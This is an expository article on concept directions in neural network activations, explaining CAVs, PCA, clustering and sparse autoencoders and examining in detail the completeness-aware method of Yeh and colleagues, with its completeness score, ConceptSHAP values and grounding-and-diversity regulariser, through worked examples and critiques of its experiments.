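# Training concept directions in neural networks to match real examples and stay distinct

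## Concept directions and the two demands made of them

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that stands for one property a person can name, such as "grass" or "necktie". Researchers use these vectors to find out which properties a network has learned from its data, to measure how far a prediction depends on one of them, and to strengthen or remove a property while the network runs. Most of these uses need a set of directions, one per concept. The set is useful only if each direction matches something real in the data and no two stand for the same thing, but none of the usual methods guarantees both.

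### Activations, patches and cosine similarity

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called the input's activation at that layer. If a layer outputs 512 numbers, each input's activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

Many networks process an input in parts, called patches, and each patch has its own activation vector. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes this for VGG-16, an image classifier that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The network's fifth block of layers outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, so one picture yields 49 patches, each with a 512-number vector. Each patch covers a square 164 pixels wide that overlaps its neighbours. For film reviews, the paper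 uses ten consecutive words as a patch.

The dot product compares a patch with a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a patch with activation a = (3, 4) and two directions of length one, c = (1, 0) and d = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of a with c is 3, and with d it is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Doubling a would double both numbers without changing the patch's direction. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. The length of a is √(9 + 16) = 5, so its cosine similarity is 0.6 with c and 0.96 with d, which means the patch points close to the direction of d. The cosine between c and d is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Yeh and colleagues scale both patches and concept directions to length one, so their dot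 products are cosines.

### Why researchers treat concepts as directions

Looking for a concept in a single neuron, that is, one coordinate of the activation, is the simplest approach, but it often fails. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, examined a neuron in a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3 that responded strongly to both apples and sports scenes. They took the 100 pictures that activated it most and grouped them by their activations across all 2,048 coordinates of the layer. Apples and sports fell into separate groups, and the average of each group gave a direction for that theme alone. One explanation for why single neurons mix concepts is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to spread them over shared coordinates.

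Arithmetic on word vectors supports the same idea. In some language models, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one fixed vector stands for the change of gender. The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects this and later evidence for it. In 2024, for example, researchers found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge.

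The survey also lists concepts that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are clean directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well enough to be useful. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers redefined the concept as "my piece" against "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is testable only for a stated model, layer, concept and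 dataset. Training may therefore fail to find a stable direction for a concept because the definition is wrong or because the network does not store the concept as a direction, and a regulariser cannot fix either problem.

### Four ways to get directions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, which is derived from labelled examples. An analyst gathers pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then runs both through a trained network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two groups, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. The method can work with few examples, as some of the paper's experiments used 30 pictures from a search engine, but someone has to think of the concept first.

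Clustering removes the need for concept labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) cuts about 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans, into segments at three levels of detail and passes every segment through a trained classifier. The k-means algorithm then groups the activations by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. After outliers are removed, each group is a concept and its centre gives the direction.

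Principal component analysis (PCA) also works without labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It cannot detect anything that does not vary. If every picture in a set shows a dog's head, the head contributes little variance and PCA may miss it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels on the stored activations of another, already trained network. Its encoder turns each activation into a list of scores, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up vectors from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its score. These vectors are the decoder directions, and there are usually more of them than dimensions in the activation space.

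*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes the three unsupervised methods in a common form. The activations are the rows of a matrix A, and each method looks for a matrix of scores U and a matrix of directions V that minimize the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖². In k-means, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every activation belongs to exactly one concept. PCA requires the columns of V to be at right angles to each other. An SAE computes U with a neural network and limits how many scores can be nonzero.

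A small reconstruction error does not show that the directions are the right ones. Fel and colleagues applied PCA and k-means to the classifier ResNet-50, using images from ten classes. PCA reconstructed the activations better than k-means, with a relative error of 0.54 against 0.66, but its directions changed far more from one subset of the data to another (0.38 against 0.08, where lower is more stable). SAEs have a similar weakness. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite findings that training the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points can produce very different concepts.

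All four methods analyse a network that has already been trained. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from methods that build concepts into a network so that its predictions pass through them. The two demands discussed in this section come from a design of the latter type.

### Grounding and diversity

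Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed classifiers that compute a few concept scores for each input and combine them into a prediction, using weights that also depend on the input. They proposed three criteria for the concepts. Fidelity means the scores keep the relevant information about the input. Later work on completeness, the share of a network's accuracy recoverable from concept scores alone, has a similar aim. Diversity means "inputs should be representable with few non-overlapping concepts". Grounding means people can immediately understand each concept.

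For concept directions, grounding requires each direction to lie close to the activations of real examples that share a recognisable property, and diversity requires the directions to differ from one another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola encouraged diversity through sparsity, so that few concepts were active on any one input, and provided grounding after training by showing the training examples that scored highest for each concept. They did not impose either requirement on vectors.

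Neither measure is enough for a set of directions. A common sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the scores. A concept with a score of 4 adds 4 to the penalty, and so do two identical copies with scores of 2 each. Both rebuild the same activation, so the penalty doesn't favor merging the copies. The display isn't enough either, because every direction has highest-scoring examples. Kim and colleagues had warned of the same problem, since even a random collection of pictures produces a CAV. They trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept it only if its measured effect on the network's predictions was consistent.

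Ghorbani and colleagues combined the two demands in a criterion they called coherency, which requires a concept's examples to look alike and to look different from those of other concepts. Yeh and colleagues included both demands in a training objective, with one term that rewards closeness to real patches and another that penalises similarity between directions.

The training objective needs two terms because a set of directions can match real examples without being distinct, or the reverse. Suppose someone trains five directions on photographs of animals and all five end up representing grass. The closest patches to each are lawns and meadows, so every direction looks acceptable when inspected alone. Yet the cosines between them are close to 1, and the set contains one concept instead of five. Milder versions of this occur in practice. Yeh and colleagues trained 70 directions on pictures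 of 50 kinds of animal, then deleted one of any two whose dot product exceeded 0.95. Only 53 were left, even though their objective already penalised similarity between directions.

Five directions drawn at random in a 512-dimensional space look almost perfectly separated, because the cosine between two random directions there is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, in size. But the image patches closest to one of these directions may be a piece of pavement, an ear and some sky, with nothing in common that a person could name. Lee and colleagues note that the low cosines between random directions in high dimensions have already weakened one line of evidence, which treated right angles between concept vectors as a sign of meaningful structure.

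Diversity also doesn't require concept directions to be orthogonal. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that are far from orthogonal, and they considered this natural. PCA would make these directions orthogonal. How much overlap to allow depends on whether the concepts are independent, and on what kind of independence is meant.

### Reading and writing directions

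One vector per concept is a simplification, because detecting a concept and adding it are different operations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat the activation x of a patch as a sum. With two concepts, and leaving out noise and a constant offset,

x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂.

Here α₁ is the amount of the first concept in the patch, and s₁ is its writing direction, the vector that the concept's presence adds. To get α₁ back from x, one takes the dot product of x with a reading direction w₁. The answer is exact if w₁ · s₁ = 1 and w₁ · s₂ = 0. (The paper's own terms are "encoding" and "decoding" directions.)

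Suppose the writing directions are s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Since w₁ · s₁ = 1, the first entry of w₁ is 1. Since w₁ · s₂ = 0, the second entry y must satisfy 0.6 + 0.8y = 0, which gives y = −0.75. So w₁ = (1, −0.75), and the same steps give w₂ = (0, 1.25).

A patch with two units of the first concept and one of the second has the activation 2s₁ + s₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The reading directions correctly give 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Using the writing directions as detectors would give 2.6 and 2.2 instead, and a patch with one unit of the second concept and none of the first would still score 0.6 for the first. Using a reading direction for writing also causes errors. Adding w₁ to an activation to strengthen the first concept raises the amount of that concept by about 1.56 and lowers that of the second by about 0.94.

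The measured similarity between the concepts also depends on which set of vectors is compared. The cosine between s₁ and s₂ is 0.6, while the cosine between w₁ and w₂ is −0.6. The reading directions point the same way as the writing directions only when the writing directions are at right angles to each other. Exact reading directions exist for every concept only if no writing direction is a linear combination of the others, which is impossible when a dictionary has more vectors than the space has dimensions. An SAE therefore has to rely on its encoder to set small false scores to zero.

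Classifier weights, and so ordinary CAVs, are reading directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed how far these can be from the writing direction. They inserted artificial concepts into pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared the activations of the same picture with and without the concept. They then estimated the concept's direction both from the weights of a linear classifier and from the difference between the average activations of pictures with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true writing direction, although the classifier was better at telling the two groups apart. This is what one would expect from the example in the plane, where w₁ reads its concept by tilting away from s₂. *Do vision models know that three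 is three?* (2026) also reports that, in vision models, being able to separate a concept with a linear classifier does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating it.

Cosines between directions also depend on the coordinates of the layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that reading and writing vectors change in different ways when the activation space is rescaled. If we stretch the vertical axis of the example by a factor of two, the second writing direction becomes (0.6, 1.6), and its cosine with s₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The first reading direction becomes (1, −0.375) and still recovers the same amounts. A separation penalty based on cosines would therefore fall even though the concepts have not changed. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but other changes, such as rescaling each coordinate separately,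 generally do not. A cut-off like the 0.95 of Yeh and colleagues is therefore specific to the layer and scaling for which it was chosen.

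## Learning concept directions without labels: the completeness-aware method

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues released the first method to combine grounding and diversity in one training objective, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The method needs no concept labels, but it does use the original task's labels, such as "rabbit" or "positive review", because it trains the directions to preserve the network's ability to predict them.

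### From patches to a prediction

The method splits a trained classifier f into two parts at one layer. The first part, Φ, turns an input into T patch activations, each with d numbers. The second part, h, turns those activations into a probability for every class.

Yeh and colleagues choose the layer by starting near the output, where patches are large and concepts abstract, and moving back until they reach a layer the user is happy with. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that happiness is an "extremely subjective" measure. The choice affects which concepts the method finds. On animal photographs, moving back one block of layers shrank the patches from 127 to 95 pixels across, and the directions then picked out smaller things such as eyes and fur.

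Once the layer is fixed, the method scales every patch activation φ(xₜ) to length one and takes its dot product with each of m concept directions c₁, …, cₘ, which also have length one. It sets every dot product below a threshold β to zero because a low value shows only that the patch is not close to the concept. Then it rescales each patch's resulting vector of m scores to length one.

Suppose a patch has dot products of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1 with three directions, and β is 0.2. The third score becomes zero because it is below β. Dividing the other two by the length of the vector they form, √(0.36 + 0.2025) = 0.75, gives final scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A patch with dot products of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the same scores, although it lies further from both concepts. The scores therefore measure the mix of concepts in a patch, not how strongly the patch shows them.

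Joining the scores of all patches gives one list v(x) of T × m numbers. In the VGG-16 layer with 49 patches of 512 numbers each, 70 directions would replace 25,088 activations with 3,430 scores. A small network g, with two layers and 500 hidden units, maps the scores back to T × d activations, which the original h then processes as if they came from Φ. If the directions capture the information the classifier relies on, h(g(v(x))) should predict the class about as well as f(x) does.

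Yeh and colleagues go back through h instead of using the simpler design of training a new network to predict the class directly from the scores. They do this because the result then depends on the architecture and weights of the classifier under study, and because there is much less to train.

Training maximizes

log h_y(g(v(x))) + R(c),

where h_y is the probability of the correct class y and R(c) is the regulariser, which contains the two terms for grounding and diversity. The method adjusts the directions and g together by stochastic gradient descent, that is, in small steps after each batch of examples. The same reviewer pointed out that the best g depends on the directions, so that one might expect to refit g after every change to them. Yeh and colleagues answer that when joint training converges, g is at least a local optimum for the final directions. Anyone who reimplements the method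 should keep h fixed, because a retrained h would no longer be part of the classifier that the directions are supposed to explain. Finding the directions and scoring their importance took about three hours for the animal photographs on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and under 20 minutes for the smaller datasets.

The paper also interprets its objective probabilistically, by analogy with topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of hidden topics. In this interpretation, each patch has a hidden concept assignment, and the assignments together determine the label. The exact likelihood would average the label's probability over all possible assignments, but Yeh and colleagues compute the probability once, from the average assignment. The reviewer called this approximation "extremely poor" unless the assignments vary little. The objective still makes sense without the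 analogy, as an attempt to keep the classifier's accuracy.

### The completeness score

Completeness measures how much of that accuracy the concept scores preserve. Let A_c be the best accuracy that any g can reach from the concept scores on validation data, A_f the accuracy of the original classifier, and a_r the accuracy of random guessing. The completeness score is

η = (A_c − a_r) / (A_f − a_r).

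Completeness is 0 if the best predictions from the concept scores are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 if they are as accurate as the classifier. For a classifier that distinguishes 50 animals and is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 2 per cent of the time. If the best predictions from the concept scores are right 85.6 per cent of the time, completeness is (0.856 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.95.

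Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, so a completeness of 1 doesn't mean that the concept scores reproduce the classifier's output on every input. Two predictors that are each right on 90 per cent of inputs can disagree on up to 20 per cent of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

In the simplest case no training is necessary. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for a single concept that is either present or absent and a classifier f that outputs +1 or −1. The best accuracy in recovering f's output from the concept is

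½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

with the sum over present and absent. Say the concept is present in half the inputs, and f outputs +1 on 90 per cent of inputs with it and 30 per cent of inputs without it. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.4, so the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. Common sense agrees: guess +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and you are right 90 and 70 per cent of the time.

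Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive-or (XOR) function to show why a set of concepts needs its own score. In this example, m independent yes-or-no features are each present with probability one half, and the model outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present. With three features, knowing the first two gives no information about the output, because the third can always flip it. Completeness is therefore 0 for any two features and 1 for all three. The formula above also gives 0 for one feature alone, because both averages are zero and the accuracy is one half.

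Scores for single concepts don't show whether a set of concepts is enough to recover the model's predictions. Kim and colleagues' test for CAVs measures how the model's output changes after a small step along one concept direction. In the XOR model, switching on the third feature raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half, so it has no consistent effect, even though no prediction is possible without it. An analyst could also have ten concepts that each score well and still be unable to recover the model's predictions from them.

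Another NeurIPS reviewer considered the XOR example more pathological than typical, since a subset of concepts usually gives partial information. That seems right, and the completeness score also handles cases where a subset is partly informative. The reviewer also worried that if concepts only help once all of them are present, they may be hard to find in training. Gradient descent relies on partial improvements, which a pure XOR does not provide.

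The score can also be computed for concepts from other sources. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests computing it, without the threshold β, for concepts that users have labelled by hand. A low score would mean that users should label more concepts. PCA directions maximize a version of completeness based on squared error, but only under conditions that Yeh and colleagues call extremely stringent, such as h preserving all distances. In real networks, a small error at one layer can grow into a large one at the output, although Kůr and colleagues have since derived limits on that growth.

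A more serious weakness is that g is itself a trained network. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a measure of this kind on a ResNet-50 that recognizes the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. They used the weight vectors of its last layer as concept directions, one per class. Since the classifier computes its class scores from these vectors, no directions could explain the last layer better. Yet with a trained g, the reconstructed predictions agreed with the classifier's top class on only 9.02 per cent of images, compared with 97.6 per cent for random directions.

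Their setup computed each class score from one direction, whereas the g of Yeh and colleagues receives all concept scores at once. The results still bear on completeness. A suitable g exists for the weight vectors, so the 9.02 per cent reflects a failure of training. Completeness is defined by the best possible g, but the measured score depends on the g that training finds. The 97.6 per cent shows that a flexible g can recover the right class from directions that represent no concept, so a high completeness score is no evidence of grounding. In the objective of Yeh and colleagues, the regulariser is meant to ground the directions.

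### ConceptSHAP: dividing completeness among the concepts

Completeness belongs to the whole set. To say how much each concept contributes, Yeh and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and called the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time in some order and noting how much completeness rises when concept i joins. Its ConceptSHAP value is the average rise over all possible orders. In the form given by Yeh and colleagues,

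sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)],

where S runs over all subsets of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S.

In an XOR of two features, whichever feature is added second raises completeness from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the completeness of the full set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never changes completeness gets zero, and the values for a sum of two completeness scores are the sums of the separate values. A per-class version measures completeness only on inputs of one class, so an analyst can list the concepts that matter most for "squirrel", for example.

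Interchangeable concepts must receive equal values, so an important concept can look unimportant if the set contains several copies of it. Suppose one direction gives a completeness of 0.8 by itself, and training produces two copies of it. Both together still give 0.8, so each copy gets a value of 0.4. With four copies, each would get 0.2. Yeh and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting near-copies before they computed the values.

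Calculating the importance values exactly requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. Because 53 concepts have about 9 quadrillion subsets, the paper estimates the values by regression on a sample. The values also reveal little about how the concepts combine into a prediction. When Kumar and Ahuja predicted classes in Caltech-101 by adding up the concept scores, weighted by importance, ConceptSHAP matched the classifier's top class on 6.3 per cent of images. A weighted sum is a harsh test for a method that relies on a nonlinear g. According to the study's preprint, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), the directions also came from a modified third-party reimplementation, which had to cover 101 classes with 100 directions.

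### The regulariser

The regulariser consists of an example term and a separation penalty:

R(c) = λ₁ · (1 / mK) Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Tₖ} φ(x) · cₖ − λ₂ · (1 / m(m − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} cⱼ · cₖ.

Tₖ is the set of the K training patches closest to direction cₖ. The first part is the average cosine between each direction and its K nearest patches, and the second is the average cosine between pairs of different directions. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts.

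Suppose three directions have an average cosine of 0.8 with their nearest patches, and the cosines between pairs of directions are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.4. With both weights at 0.1, R(c) = 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04.

K should reflect how often a concept is likely to occur. Yeh and colleagues set it to half the average class size. The animal dataset has 26,905 training images in 50 classes, about 538 per class, so K would be about 269. When training on batches, they use

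K = (batch size × average class ratio) / 2,

where the average class ratio is the average number of examples per class divided by the total number of examples. If each example has one label, this ratio is 1 divided by the number of classes. A batch of 500 animal photographs gives K = 5, and a batch of 100 gives K = 1, so with many classes and small batches the example term rests on very few patches at each step.

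The paper uses λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 for its synthetic images and film reviews, with thresholds β of 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. For the animal photographs it uses λ₁ = λ₂ = 10 and β = 0. Yeh and colleagues explain that the deeper network used for the photographs made optimization harder, so they strengthened the regulariser to keep the concepts interpretable.

This hundredfold difference in λ₁ changes how much the example term matters relative to prediction. A uniform guess among 50 classes has a log-probability of about −3.9, and a certain, correct prediction has 0. If training averages the log-probability over inputs, better predictions can therefore add at most about 3.9 over guessing. Raising the average cosine between directions and their patches from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 4 when λ₁ = 10, but only 0.04 when λ₁ = 0.1. So the example term could matter as much as prediction for the photographs, while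 for the small datasets it mostly affected which directions were selected from sets that predicted about equally well.

Because of this competition, they advise choosing the largest weights that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. The two weights can differ. Zhao, Joty and colleagues used the same regulariser for text classifiers in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023), and they recommend λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.5.

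### A test with known concepts

To check whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew those concepts in advance. Each of 15 shapes appears in an image with probability one half, independently of the others, in a random colour and position. The image's 15 yes-or-no labels are logical functions of only five of the shapes, such as "shape 2 or shape 5" or "shape 2 XOR shape 3". A network with five convolutional layers, trained on 48,000 images, predicted the labels with an accuracy of 0.999.

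The researchers then extracted five directions with each of five methods: their own, PCA, k-means, and two versions of the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues, one on patches and one on image segments. Twenty graduate students each judged two randomly chosen methods, so each method had eight judges. For every direction, they looked at its ten nearest images and chose which of 15 shapes the images most clearly shared. A direction counted as correct if the chosen shape was one of the five relevant ones and the method had not already produced it.

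The researchers also computed an alignment score without human judges. For each of the five relevant shapes, they found the direction that best predicts whether the shape is in the image, using a simple cut-off. The score is the average accuracy over the five shapes. Each shape is in half of the images, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Correct concepts (of 5) | Answers agreeing with the most common choice (of 5) | Alignment |
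|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-aware method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |

The other methods failed in different ways. The patch version of Ghorbani and colleagues' method found the same shape twice. One PCA direction had two shapes in all ten of its nearest images, so it matched no single concept. One k-means direction matched a real shape that had no effect on the labels.

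PCA and k-means use only the activations, with no information about which of the 15 shapes the labels depend on. The completeness-aware method has a term that provides this information by training on the labels, so the count of correct concepts favours it. Agreement between judges is a fairer measure of whether a direction shows something recognizable, and on that measure the method's lead over k-means is small, 5.0 against 4.75.

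The experiment's design also makes it hard to tell whether the separation penalty helped keep the directions distinct. Five directions had to account for labels that depend on five shapes. If two directions had represented the same shape, another shape would have been missing and accuracy would have dropped, so the completeness term alone was enough to discourage duplicates here.

Because the shapes were sampled independently, the test cannot show how the method handles concepts that usually occur together. Any two shapes appear together in a quarter of the images, and one appears without the other in half, so the training set has thousands of images that distinguish them. In photographs of animals, however, antlers rarely appear without a deer's head. A single direction for "antlers and head" may then predict the labels as well as separate directions would, and its nearest patches would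 look consistent.

### Film reviews

For text, Yeh and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset, 37,500 for training and 12,500 for testing. The classifier, a four-layer convolutional network, classified reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. They trained four directions on ten-word patches, and these directions reached a completeness of 0.97. Since random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 when predicting from the concept scores.

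The 500 phrases closest to the first direction are mostly open criticism, and the word "worst" occurs 168 times in them. The phrases closest to the second direction are milder complaints, often containing words such as "not", "even" and "doesn't". Those closest to the fourth are praise, with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The third direction is harder to name. Yeh and colleagues describe it as discussion of the plot without direct judgement, but its nearest phrases include "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate" as well as a remark about a character's crush. Even when phrases are close in activation space, a person may not be able to say what they share.

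In another experiment, the researchers added five phrases, drawn at random from the 500 nearest to one concept direction, to the end of every test review. The average prediction was originally 0.516, where higher means more positive.

| Appended text | Average prediction | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | |
| Five random sentences | 0.498 | |
| Concept 1 (open criticism) | 0.103 | 0.280 |
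| Concept 2 (milder complaints) | 0.364 | 0.306 |
| Concept 3 (plot) | 0.594 | 0.174 |
| Concept 4 (praise) | 0.678 | 0.141 |

They added the row with random sentences after a reviewer asked for a control, and it shows that the extra length hardly affects the prediction. All four concepts shift the prediction the expected way. But a phrase about a waste of time would probably lower the score from any competent sentiment classifier, no matter which method found the phrase. The experiment therefore confirms that the phrases near a direction carry the sentiment attributed to it, but not that the classifier uses the direction.

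Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value, although concept 1 changes the prediction far more. Yeh and colleagues suspect that concept 2 adds more to completeness because it detects weakly negative reviews that concept 1 would miss. The four values add up to 0.901, but the first Shapley condition requires a total of 0.97. Estimating the values by regression may explain the gap.

Zhao and colleagues tested the directions more directly, by removing them. They used Yeh and colleagues' objective to train directions on a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, that classified IMDB reviews. Then they set one concept at a time to zero and measured the change in how accurately the rest recovered BERT's predictions. The average change was 0.06 percentage points, compared with 9.47 for their own method, which adds a term that rewards large changes. Their method's lead is unsurprising because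 they trained it on nearly the quantity they measured, but 0.06 points is still a very small change. In their view, an objective that rewards only recoverable predictions will also reward features that merely correlate with the prediction. Overlap between the directions could also explain the small change, because removing one of two near-copies removes almost no information.

### Animal photographs and the evidence for the regulariser

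The photographs came from the Animals with Attributes dataset, with 2,965 images held out for evaluation. The classifier was an Inception-V3 with a test accuracy of 0.9. Yeh and colleagues looked for concepts across all 50 classes at once, and many of the directions were shared between classes. One matched grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another matched the oval heads and large black eyes of rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Others matched sky or sea, sandy ground, and a grey background like asphalt. The paper's gallery shows only directions whose average cosine with their nearest patches in the class exceeded 0.8, so readers can't see what the less well-grounded directions look like.

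In a small human study, the researchers took one top concept for each of three animals from the completeness-aware method, k-means and PCA. Ten participants saw four images of a concept and picked which of three further images belonged with them. They were right 73.3 per cent of the time for the completeness-aware method, 60 per cent for k-means and 26.7 per cent for PCA, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Each percentage is based on 30 answers about three concepts. The completeness-aware method had 22 correct answers and k-means had 18, which is too small a difference to establish that the method's concepts are easier to recognize. The result for PCA is clearer, because participants did no better than guessing.

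The separation penalty did not prevent duplicates in this experiment, and even with λ₂ set to 10, the researchers had to delete 17 near-copies from their 70 directions. The penalty averages signed dot products over all 2,415 pairs, so a few near-copies barely raise it. The other terms did little to prevent copies either. Once the 70 directions contain enough information to predict the class, another copy does not lower completeness, and two directions in the same dense group of patches can both do well on the example term. The deletion rule removed only the extreme cases, because its cut-off of 0.95 allowed any two directions more than about 18 degrees apart.

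In the paper's one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see its effect, Yeh and colleagues dropped the completeness term and kept the regulariser. Completeness fell far below that of the full method, which shows that closeness to patches and separation alone do not produce directions that preserve the predictions. They report no run without the separation penalty or without the example term, so their experiments support the objective as a whole but do not show how much either half of the regulariser adds.

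Their sensitivity plots come closest to filling this gap. When they varied λ₁, λ₂ and β one at a time on the synthetic images, completeness and alignment both stayed above 0.93 for weights between 0.05 and 0.3 and thresholds between 0 and 0.3. On the photographs, completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights between 2 and 20. A user can therefore expect good predictions without tuning these settings carefully, at least on data like these. But the weight ranges they give start above zero, and duplicate directions lower neither completeness nor alignment. To find out whether the separation penalty helps on a new dataset, one would have to train the directions again with λ₂ = 0 and compare how many pairs end up nearly identical.

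## Tying each direction to real examples

The example term, the other half of Yeh and colleagues' regulariser, rewards a direction for lying close to its nearest patches. This ties the direction to data only loosely, because training can give up some closeness to improve predictions. Some stricter methods force a direction to be a copy of a real activation or a mixture of several. Others fix the direction before training and then move the activations towards it.

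### Rewarding closeness to the nearest patches

If a direction's K nearest patches stayed fixed, the example term would be highest when the direction was their average, rescaled to length one. Training therefore moves each direction towards this average, finds its K nearest patches again, and repeats. This resembles k-means, except that two directions can share the same patches.

When K is large, a direction that starts on a rare concept can end up representing a more common one. Suppose a dataset has 50 necktie patches with activation (1, 0) and 300 collar patches with activation (0.6, 0.8), and we train a direction with only the example term. With K = 50, a direction that starts at (1, 0) stays there. With K = 250, its nearest patches are the 50 neckties and 200 of the collars. Their average is (0.68, 0.64), so the direction moves towards (0.73, 0.69), which has a cosine of 0.73 with the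 neckties and 0.99 with the collars. By then its 250 nearest patches are all collars, so it ends up representing only collars.

A small K requires too little agreement. With K = 1, every patch in the dataset earns a perfect reward, even a piece of a watermark that occurs once. Slightly larger values may not help, because patches overlap. In the VGG-16 layer described earlier, patches are 164 pixels wide and only 32 pixels apart, so all K patches can be nearly identical views of one object.

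Training in batches makes rare concepts even harder. A concept that appears in one picture out of 1,000 is missing from about 90 per cent of batches of 100 pictures, but the term still pulls the direction towards the K closest patches in those batches. K should therefore be smaller than the number of patches that show the rarest concept of interest, and larger than the number a single picture can supply. The second condition is easy to meet if each picture can contribute at most one patch.

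The term takes little compute, but it does not guarantee a minimum closeness, and the average cosine has to be compared with the average for randomly chosen patches. Many layers end with a function that sets negative numbers to zero, so cosines between their activations cannot be negative, and a direction near the overall average is fairly close to all of them. An average cosine of 0.8 with the nearest patches means little if randomly chosen patches reach 0.7.

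### Requiring a concept's activations to agree

A fixed K is awkward when some concepts are much more common than others. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the number of examples vary. Its classifier, BotCL, learns concepts without concept labels and predicts the class only from k scores between 0 and 1, one per concept. For each concept, BotCL computes an attention map that gives every position in the picture a weight. It uses these weights to combine the activations into one vector v. If a concept responds to wings, v should describe the wing in that picture.

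The individual-consistency loss compares these vectors across pictures. For concept κ, let H_κ contain the vectors from all pictures in the batch whose score for κ is above the batch average. The loss is

l_con = −(1/k) Σ_κ Σ_{v ≠ v′ in H_κ} cos(v, v′) / (|H_κ| (|H_κ| − 1)),

which is minus the average cosine between pairs, averaged over the concepts. If three pictures pass the cut-off and their pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, that concept's average is 0.7.

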